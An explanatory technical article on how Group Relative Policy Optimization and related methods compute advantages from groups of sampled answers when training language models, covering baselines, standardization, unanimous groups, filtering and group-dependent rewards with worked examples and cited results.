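# What models learn when rewards are normalized within sampled groups

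## How a model is trained on groups of sampled answers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Since 2024, one family of these methods has become common, especially for models that reason at length through mathematics and programming problems. These methods sample several answers to the same prompt, score each one, and reinforce an answer according to how its score compares with the others. The best-known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

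GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and averages the result over the length of each answer. Each step changes how much weight training gives to particular answers, prompts and words, and researchers disagree about which steps to keep.

### From a reward to a change in the model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software randomly draws one using those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield many different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

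In the simplest training step, the policy samples an answer, a scoring rule assigns it a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. The difficulty lies in choosing the adjustment. A checker that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives no indication of which parameters to change. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the probability of the answer instead of the reward:

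$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the average reward that the policy earns on prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the formula from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. This identity turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients, which a training run can estimate from a handful of samples.

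The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient splits into one term per token. A single reward for the whole answer therefore acts on every token in it. The formula does not identify which line of a solution earned the reward, so if a correct answer contains two useless paragraphs, training reinforces those paragraphs along with the rest.

### Baselines and advantages

Suppose the scoring rule gives three sampled answers 7, 8 and 9 points. The formula raises the probability of all three, including the worst. Over very many samples, the better answers would gain probability at the expense of the worse ones, because probabilities must sum to one and the formula raises the 9-point answer most strongly. But an estimate from a few samples is very noisy, so much of the change in probabilities depends on which answers happened to be sampled.

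The standard remedy is to subtract a number, the baseline, from every reward before using it. With a baseline of 8 the three answers get −1, 0 and +1, and the training pushes the worst one down directly. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer it applies to. The extra term is the baseline $b$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, and that average is zero:

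$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

So a baseline of this kind reduces the noise without changing the training objective. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the update is. A natural choice of baseline is the current policy's average reward on the prompt, so that the advantage measures how much better or worse an answer was than usual. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate that average.

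### A second network, or the rest of the group

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second neural network, called the value network or critic, alongside the policy. At each token, the critic uses the prompt and the answer so far to predict the reward to come. PPO can therefore give each token its own advantage. A token that improves the predicted outcome can get a positive advantage even if the answer eventually fails.

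A value network adds heavily to the memory and computation that training requires, because it is typically about as large as the policy. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek made this point in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO. They also noted that in language-model training the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate predictions for all the earlier tokens. Lambert adds that researchers have not settled on good practice for turning a language model into a value network.

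GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, which removes the need for the second network. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the estimate of the policy's usual reward on that prompt is 0.25. However, GRPO needs several answers to every prompt, and it gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage. Each answer's baseline also includes that answer's own reward, a complication that RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) avoids by averaging only the rewards of the other answers.

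In the original experiment, the DeepSeek team started from a 7-billion-parameter model with some training in mathematics. They used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and sampled 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens to each question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test outside the training material. These gains come from the recipe as a whole, so they don't show how much any single part of the arithmetic contributed.

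### The GRPO objective and its three operations

For each prompt $x$, the policy as it stands at the start of the step, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, samples answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The training then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\right]$$

where token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

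$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

with the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In these formulas, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Clipping removes the gradient from a token whose ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction its advantage favours, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $\beta$ sets its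 strength.

Both of these are safeguards on the size of the change. At the first update on a fresh batch the current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are identical, every ratio equals 1, and clipping has no effect; the DeepSeek team made only one update per batch. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient at that point reduces to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

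This is the policy gradient with $A_i/|y_i|$ in place of the reward. What the model learns from a group depends on how that weight is computed.

Subtracting the group mean from an answer's reward gives the centred advantage. Training makes the answer more likely if this is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing the centred advantage by the group's standard deviation gives the standardized advantage, which puts every group on the same scale however widely its rewards are spread. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, and the factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over them so that long and short answers have equal weight in the total.

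For example, a group might contain eight answers, two correct and six wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The average over all eight answers is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.

| | Each correct answer (2 of 8) | Each wrong answer (6 of 8) |
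|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| After subtracting the mean, 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Weight per token, if the answer has 500 tokens | +0.0035 | −0.0012 |

The upward and downward pushes balance: two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58, apart from rounding. Each correct answer gets three times the push of a wrong one because there are three times as many wrong ones. Had six of the eight been correct, the same correct answer would have received only +0.58, and each of the two failures −1.73. A reward of 1 has no fixed value in GRPO; its effect depends on the other answers that the policy happened to produce. (Software that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the standard deviation gets 0.463 here, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

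### Pass/fail and graded rewards

The example uses a pass/fail reward. Lambert illustrates this kind of reward with a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the answer and returns 1 if it is 77. For code, the program runs a set of tests and returns 1 only if all of them pass. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Under a pass/fail reward, the advantages in a group of a given size depend only on the number of correct answers.

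A graded reward has more than two levels. It may be the share of tests that a program passes, a score from another language model acting as judge, or the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer or which solution is right. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on training language models for mobile-phone networks, lists a bounded score based on error size as an option for forecasting tasks. GRPO began with graded rewards, since the DeepSeek team scored answers with a learned reward model. They considered this a natural fit because such models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, and GRPO uses their scores only to make such comparisons. They also tried a version that scores each reasoning step separately and gives each token the sum of the standardized rewards of the steps that end at or after it.

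The type of reward changes which answers the training discourages. Suppose four programs pass 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of their tests. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.354, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the training neither encourages nor discourages the half-working programs. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the advantages are +1.73 for the first program and −0.58 for each of the others, so the training discourages the half-working programs as much as the one that fails every test.

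### How widely developers use it

DeepSeek later used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, the open reasoning model it released in January 2025, and other developers followed. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, describes GRPO as the method behind most open-source reasoning models, and *CRAFT* calls it the "de facto" choice for training of this kind. Anyone with a suitable machine can run it with the ready-made trainer in Hugging Face's free software library, described in the *TRL documentation*. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports on running GRPO and related methods on one or a few graphics processors.

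Larger developers apply GRPO well beyond mathematics. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes GRPO training on many kinds of task at once, including competitive programming, search, chat and software tool use. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a model meant to run on local hardware, NVIDIA applied GRPO to agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row. Each update in the software-engineering stage used 64 prompts with 16 attempts each, or 1,024 attempts, and allowed total sequence lengths up to 196,608 tokens.

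Some developers have moved away from GRPO, at least in part. The Chinese company Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but returned to PPO and its critic for GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The tasks ran so long that the team cut individual attempts into pieces, which were hard to average against each other. Other developers have replaced part of the work with on-policy distillation, in which the model samples its own answers but learns from the token probabilities of stronger or more specialised teacher models, with no need to compare answers within a group. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten specialist models this way after each had gone through its own reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA added a similar stage for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their training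 recipes, which the makers of the leading closed models mostly do not.

The name GRPO covers several different calculations. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) stays close to the original, with groups of eight, a KL weight of 0.04 as in the DeepSeek experiment, and a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), on a model that writes reports on CT scans, takes the standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts and drops the KL penalty. Omitting the penalty has become common. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary with a rule-based checker because it stays accurate when the answers change. The same paper proposes Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by the group's standard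 deviation and by answer length.

In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Alibaba and several universities, compared such techniques. They found that published advice directly conflicts on whether to normalize within a group or across a batch, whether to divide by the standard deviation at all, and how to average over tokens. They suspect that differences in data, starting models and experimental settings explain much of the conflict. Developers have not settled on one method since. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) describes five training runs, all of which subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

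## Subtracting the group average, and groups that teach nothing

Subtracting the group mean is the least disputed of GRPO's three operations. The mean's one flaw as a baseline is that it includes the answer's own reward, which RLOO's baseline leaves out:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The flaw turns out to be harmless. The rewards in the group add up to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so the group mean $\bar r$ is that sum divided by $G$, and

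$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

The centred advantage is therefore the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which is 7/8 in a group of eight. In the earlier example, two of the eight answers were correct, so for each correct answer, the other seven have an average reward of 1/7. Its RLOO advantage is $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.857$, and multiplying by 7/8 gives the 0.75 in the table.

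RLOO's average update is the true policy gradient, so centring produces, on average, $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient, as Gong, Ye and colleagues note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026). This factor is the same for every answer and every prompt, so centring alone doesn't change the expected direction of the update. With groups of eight, a learning rate one seventh higher makes up the difference in size. The factor would matter only in a batch with groups of different sizes, where it would multiply the gradient from a group of four by 0.75 and the gradient from a group of 32 by 0.97.

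Centring does have one large practical effect, which also occurs in RLOO. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, that reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from answers that took a lot of compute to generate.

### How often groups are unanimous

Under a pass/fail reward the chance of this depends only on the success rate $p$ and the group size. If the policy samples its answers independently, all $G$ are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

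$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 produces a unanimous group less than 1% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1 or 0.9 the figure is 43%, and at 0.05 it is 66%. (Under a graded reward, a group in which every answer fails can still be mixed, which causes a different problem.)

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset. For each problem, the dataset records how many of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, were correct. As a check, they also drew smaller groups from the recorded attempts.

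| Share of unanimous groups | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the formula | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
| Drawn from recorded attempts | 59% | 43% | 30% | – | – |

At the common group size of eight, 44% of groups would contribute nothing. The 17% at $G = 64$ is probably too high, because the formula uses solve rates estimated from 64 attempts, which inflates the result for large groups. The 64 recorded attempts at each problem already form a group of that size, and only 11.2% of these groups were unanimous (4.0% all wrong and 7.2% all correct). Bay and Yearick treat those 11.2% of problems as unable to contribute at any group size, but a problem with a 1% success rate has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

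The average success rate of a dataset is a poor guide to the number of wasted groups. If every prompt had a success rate of 0.25, 32% of groups of four would be unanimous. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, and found 69% unanimous: 55% all wrong and 14.5% all correct. The model almost always solved some prompts and almost never solved others. Because the formula is convex in $p$, a wide spread of success rates raises the share of unanimous groups even when the average stays the same. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, this share rose towards one during training as the policy mastered more of the prompts.

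A larger group is the obvious remedy, but with a fixed budget of answers it leaves room for fewer prompts. Gong and colleagues work out the trade-off for RLOO. With $B$ prompts and $G$ answers to each, the mean squared error of the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ measure the noise among answers to the same prompt. With the product $BG$ fixed, the error is smallest at $G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. The best size differs between datasets and shifts during training, so Gong and colleagues re-estimate it every 50 steps or so.

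### Replacing unanimous groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling, the best-known alternative. The training software discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, then samples more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. The DAPO team used batches of 512 prompts with 16 answers each. If 32% of groups were discarded, as in the Big-Math table, filling such a batch would take about 750 prompts and 12,000 answers, compared with 8,192 answers without filtering. The team argues that this need not slow training much, because a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes.

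DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time, starting from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The last change, filtering out groups whose answers all got the same reward, raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, from 42 to 50. This was the largest single gain, but the gain from each change might have been different in another order.

Discarding unanimous groups and refilling the batch with other prompts doesn't change the expected direction of the update, because a unanimous group contributes nothing with or without the filter. A prompt with $p = 0.05$ gets into the filtered batch about a third as often as it is sampled, but its average update when it gets in is about three times as large as its average over all groups, zeros included, so the two effects cancel. The filter gives the batch more usable groups and makes the update less noisy. Xiong, Ye and colleagues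 (2025) object in *Reinforce-Ada* that discarding groups tilts training towards prompts of medium difficulty, since DAPO usually throws hard prompts away. The filter adds no such tilt, but they are right that it does nothing extra for hard prompts.

Redrawing the same prompt until its group is mixed has a different effect, because the prompt always stays in the batch. Its expected update is multiplied by one over the chance of a mixed group. For $G = 8$ that factor is 2.97 at $p = 0.05$ and 1.01 at $p = 0.5$, so the hard prompt's weight relative to the medium one almost triples, which changes the training objective. The simulation by Bay and Yearick includes a version labelled DAPO that resamples unanimous groups and needs 3.5 times as much sampling. It learned fastest of the methods they compared, but because it redraws prompts, its result is weak evidence about the filter that the DAPO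 team used.

In one version of their method, Xiong and colleagues sample answers to a prompt in rounds until enough are correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, getting the first correct one takes $1/p$ draws on average, which is 20 at $p = 0.05$ and two at $p = 0.5$. They connect this allocation to maximizing the average of $\log p$ instead of $p$, which weights each prompt's gradient by $1/p$. A second version samples until it has enough correct and enough wrong answers, which also keeps easy prompts useful late in training. Both versions draw up to 32 answers per prompt and keep four for the update.

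On the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ordinary GRPO averaged 45.3% across four mathematics tests when trained with groups of four, 46.1% with groups of eight and 47.3% with groups of 16. DAPO's filter reached 45.9%, and the balanced redrawing method reached 47.6%, but each redrawing step took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with groups of four. On the 7-billion-parameter version, redrawing raised the average from 53.3% to 54.6% and took 1.6 times as long. These gains are modest, and a larger fixed group gives much of the same improvement.

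Filtering can also fail to help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with filtering did worse than the run without it. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers and leave inferior ones to compare. That explanation doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which drops whole groups, because an all-correct group provides no gradient anyway. But filtering does require extra sampling, as the paper reports.

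### A fixed advantage of +1 or −1

Nie and colleagues instead drop the group mean and assign every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Training therefore makes all the answers in a group of eight less likely if they are all wrong, and more likely if they are all correct.

What this changes on average follows from a short calculation that applies to any pass/fail reward. Suppose an answer's advantage depends only on the rewards in its group, and let $a_1$ be its average value for a correct answer and $a_0$ its average for a wrong one. Averaging $\nabla \log \pi$ over the correct answers, weighted by their probabilities, gives $\nabla p$. The same average over the wrong answers gives $\nabla(1-p) = -\nabla p$. The expected update for the prompt is then

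$$a_1 \nabla p + a_0 \nabla (1-p) = (a_1 - a_0)\,\nabla p$$

The expected update depends on the advantages only through the gap between the two averages, $a_1 - a_0$. With centred advantages, $a_1 = \frac{G-1}{G}(1-p)$ and $a_0 = -\frac{G-1}{G}\,p$, so the gap is $(G-1)/G$ at every success rate. With the fixed advantage, the gap is 2. The expected update therefore has the same direction in both cases, even though unanimous groups contribute only under the fixed advantage. With groups of eight, raising the learning rate of centred training by a factor of 2.3 would give an expected update of the same size as the fixed advantage does.

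Unanimous groups supply part of that 2. Nie and colleagues prove that the all-wrong groups contribute $(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$, which raises the chance that at least one of $G$ answers succeeds. At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, the coefficient is 0.70 out of the 2. Making sampled wrong answers less likely shifts probability to all other answers. On average some of it goes to correct ones, though any one step may mostly raise the probability of other wrong answers.

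The fixed advantage makes updates noisier on hard prompts. It is twice the difference between the reward and a baseline of 0.5, which is a poor estimate of the average reward on those prompts. When both methods are rescaled to give the same expected update, the mean squared advantage at $p = 0.05$ is 0.25 with the fixed baseline and 0.054 with RLOO in groups of eight. At $p = 0.5$, the fixed baseline is slightly better, at 0.25 against 0.286.

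Nie and colleagues compared the fixed advantage with standardized advantages in 200-step runs on Qwen3.5-9B. They call the standardized baseline DrGRPO, although it still divides by the standard deviation, a step that Dr. GRPO removes. Before this training, the model scored 25.5% on GSM8K.

| Test | Group size | Standardized | Fixed +1/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |
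| MATH-500 | 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 32.3% | 29.3% |

The 45-point difference in the first row comes from an extreme setting. Each update used only four groups, and 69% of groups were unanimous, so an average step had little more than one mixed group to learn from. Doubling the group size and changing some other settings removed most of the difference. The gap was also smaller when Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 200 of the GSM8K questions. The untrained model was already right 81.4% of the time, the standardized run 85.3% and the fixed-advantage run 93.2%. Much of the gap in the main test may therefore reflect how soon each run learned to finish its answers in a form the grader accepted. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the result for groups of eight was reversed, and the three fixed-advantage runs differed widely. Nie and colleagues did not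 compare their method with DAPO's filter.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a milder method, AVSPO, which gives all the answers in a unanimous group the same non-zero advantage and leaves mixed groups alone. The paper proves that this changes a batch's gradient by at most a constant times the share of its groups that are unanimous.

Whether reinforcing a group of successes helps is a separate question. When $p$ is close to 1, it has little room to rise, so the expected gain from an all-correct group is small, but the noise from pushing up a few particular answers is not. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training only on about 4,300 MATH problems for which all eight sampled answers from the untrained model were correct, then measuring the average score on eight benchmarks.

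| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two imaginary zero rewards added to the group | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Correct solutions with the final answer replaced by a wrong one | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Two wrong solutions written by the model on request | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The imaginary zeros lower the group's mean and give each of the eight correct answers an advantage of about +0.47, much as a fixed positive advantage would. On the larger model, this produced worse results than no training. Replacing the final answer of a correct solution did similar damage, presumably because it penalizes sound reasoning. The method that worked was to ask the model for incorrect solutions and put two of them into the group in place of correct ones. These come from a different prompt, so the update no longer has the expected value derived above, but the group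 now contains real failures to compare with the successes. The improvement over GRPO was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (25.6 against 25.0).

### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that centring itself is at fault. They compare an answer's centred advantage $\hat A_i = r_i - \bar r$ with the value it would have if the true success rate were known, $A_i = r_i - p$. Their main theorem assumes pass/fail rewards and considers only mixed groups:

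$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_i - A_i \mid \text{mixed group}\big] \;\begin{cases} < 0 & \text{if } p < 1/2\\ = 0 & \text{if } p = 1/2\\ > 0 & \text{if } p > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

The theorem is correct because a mixed group on a hard prompt contains at least one success, which tends to push the group's mean above the prompt's success rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues derive a corollary that correct answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too weak a penalty. They conclude that a model can learn too little from hard prompts and exploit easy ones too much.

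When $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, the chance of a mixed group is 0.337, and the mean reward in mixed groups averages 0.149, about three times the true success rate.

A correct answer has seven companions, of which $7 \times 0.05 = 0.35$ are correct on average. The group mean is then $1.35/8 = 0.169$, and the average advantage is 0.831. Restricting the average to mixed groups does not visibly change these figures, because a group with one correct answer on such a hard prompt is almost certain to contain a wrong one. A wrong answer is in a mixed group only if at least one companion is correct, which has probability 0.302. In those groups, the expected number of correct companions rises from 0.35 to 1.16, and the average advantage is $-1.16/8 = -0.145$.

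| $p = 0.05$, $G = 8$ | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups | 7/8 of the true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.95 | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Wrong answer | −0.05 | −0.145 | −0.044 | −0.044 |

The shortfall for correct answers is almost exactly the constant factor of 7/8 from the start of this section. In general, the ratio of a correct answer's average advantage in mixed groups to its true advantage is $\frac{7}{8}/(1-p^7)$, which rises only from 0.875 to 0.882 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5. The advantages of correct answers to very hard and moderately hard prompts are therefore too small by nearly the same proportion, and a higher learning rate can compensate for this. The distortion that depends on difficulty affects the wrong answers. Their penalty is almost three times too large in mixed groups and zero in unanimous groups. Averaged over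 all groups, it is again 7/8 of its true value. On easy prompts, the roles of correct and wrong answers are reversed.

Yang, Chen and colleagues themselves state that the mean error is zero when unanimous groups are included. Their claim is true of mixed groups, but it has little consequence for centred training because the expected update is an average over all groups. It does matter if a method keeps redrawing a prompt's group until the group is mixed, but then hard prompts get too much weight in the expected update, which is the opposite of the problem the paper describes. Standardized advantages also change the weights of prompts, but they do so because they are divided by the standard deviation.

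The proposed correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate of the policy's accuracy across batches, called the anchor. If a group's success rate is below the anchor by a distance $M$, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of its correct answers by $e^{M}$ and those of its wrong answers by $e^{-M}$. If the success rate is above the anchor, it does the reverse. A constant then scales all the weights. With an anchor of 0.5 and one correct answer in eight, the multipliers before this scaling are 1.45 for the correct answer and 0.69 for each wrong one.

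Yang, Chen and colleagues report averages over five mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics: GRPO | with HA-DW | Programming: GRPO | with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 72.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 48.4 |

Adding HA-DW to DAPO raised the mathematics averages by 2.7, 2.7 and 1.6 points. The gains are fairly consistent, although AMC23 alone accounts for 1.7 of the 2.9 points gained on the 8-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, the 4-billion-parameter model improved mainly on the harder problems, where it gained 3.4 points.

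These results do not establish that a bias in centring was limiting GRPO's performance. By the calculation in the previous subsection, HA-DW changes the gap $a_1 - a_0$ and so changes how much each prompt counts. Applied to centred advantages with the anchor at 0.5 and the scaling constant at 1, it produces a gap of 1.20 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.89 at $p = 0.5$, while plain centring gives 0.875 at both. HA-DW may work because extra weight on hard prompts is useful. This fits one of the paper's comparisons, in which the 4-billion-parameter model still reached between 47.8 and 48.1 with anchors fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, most of the way from 46.5 to 48.7.

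### Rewards that depend on the other answers

The argument for centring assumes that an answer's reward does not depend on the other answers in its group. Developers increasingly use rewards that violate this assumption. Some add a bonus for differing from the other answers, to keep a model from repeating itself, and others reward the group as a whole for matching a target, such as the spread of opinion in a population. The rewards of the other answers then depend on answer $i$, and so does any baseline computed from them.

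Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequence. For an answer $y$, let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward it can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other $G-1$ answers can expect when $y$ is in their group. The gradient of the group's average reward weights each answer by $\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)$. The centred advantage weights it, up to a constant, by

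$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

With an ordinary reward, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every answer and drops out. When it varies between answers, subtracting the group average gives it the wrong sign, so an answer that raises the rewards of the others in its group is penalized for it. RLOO has the same expected direction, so it has the same problem.

The failure is easiest to see with two answers per prompt. Suppose each answer has a quality of 0.8, and the reward is quality multiplied by 3 if the answers differ and by 1 if they are identical. Two different answers then earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. Both answers in a group always get the same reward, so subtracting the group average leaves advantages of zero and the bonus for variety has no effect. In a group of $G$ answers, if the bonus is based on symmetric comparisons between pairs, subtracting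 the average keeps only $(G-2)/(2(G-1))$ of its intended weight. That is one third at $G = 4$, three sevenths at $G = 8$, and less than half at any group size.

Matching a distribution goes wrong in a similar way. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a survey question, and the reward is designed to make the model answer yes equally often. According to the formula Gao and colleagues derive, training with centred advantages settles at 100% yes with groups of two, 80% with groups of four and about 73% with groups of eight. Very large groups would bring it down only to 70%.

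The test used Qwen3.5-9B and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from respondents in many countries. Before training, the squared distance between the model's answers and the human ones was 0.20. Centred training with groups of two raised it to 0.49, as the model collapsed onto the majority answer. Groups of four or eight lowered it to 0.18, and training without a group baseline lowered it to 0.13. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help.

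Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with $G$ times the difference between the group's mean reward and the mean reward the group would have without that answer. Groups of two need a slightly different calculation, because removing one answer leaves the other with nothing to differ from. Team-GRPO restores the true gradient, and it needs no extra model calls when rewards are built from pairwise comparisons. On GlobalOpinionQA, it reduced the distance to between 0.07 and 0.08 at all three group sizes. Increasing the bonus can also work for symmetric comparisons, by a factor of three at $G = 4$, but never with groups of two. It also does not work in general when the reward multiplies diversity by quality.

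NoveltyBench counts how many distinct answers a model gives in ten attempts at an open-ended request. The untrained model averaged 4.33. Training with a quality-times-diversity reward and groups of two reduced this to 2.65 with centred advantages and raised it to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. The Team-GRPO model's first attempts averaged 8.51 for quality, below the 9.04 of the model trained with centred advantages but above the untrained model's 7.58.

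## Rewarding the least-bad answer when every sample fails

When every answer in a group fails, a graded reward, unlike a pass/fail one, can still tell the failures apart, and subtracting the group mean then gives the better ones a positive advantage. If $c$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct, centring reinforces a failed answer exactly when

$$\bar r < r_i < c$$

If all the answers fail and their rewards differ, at least one gets a positive advantage, because the highest reward in the group is above the mean. A failed answer can also get a positive advantage in a group that contains a success, if the other failures score low enough. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

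In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat this as a flaw in GRPO and give an example from their training of a verifier. The model read a question and two candidate solutions, then rated each −2, −1, 1 or 2 according to how likely it was to be correct. For one Python problem, the first solution was correct, but the model rated it −1 and the incorrect one 1. This wrong verdict earned a reward of −1, but it received an advantage of +0.125 because the group's mean reward was −1.125.

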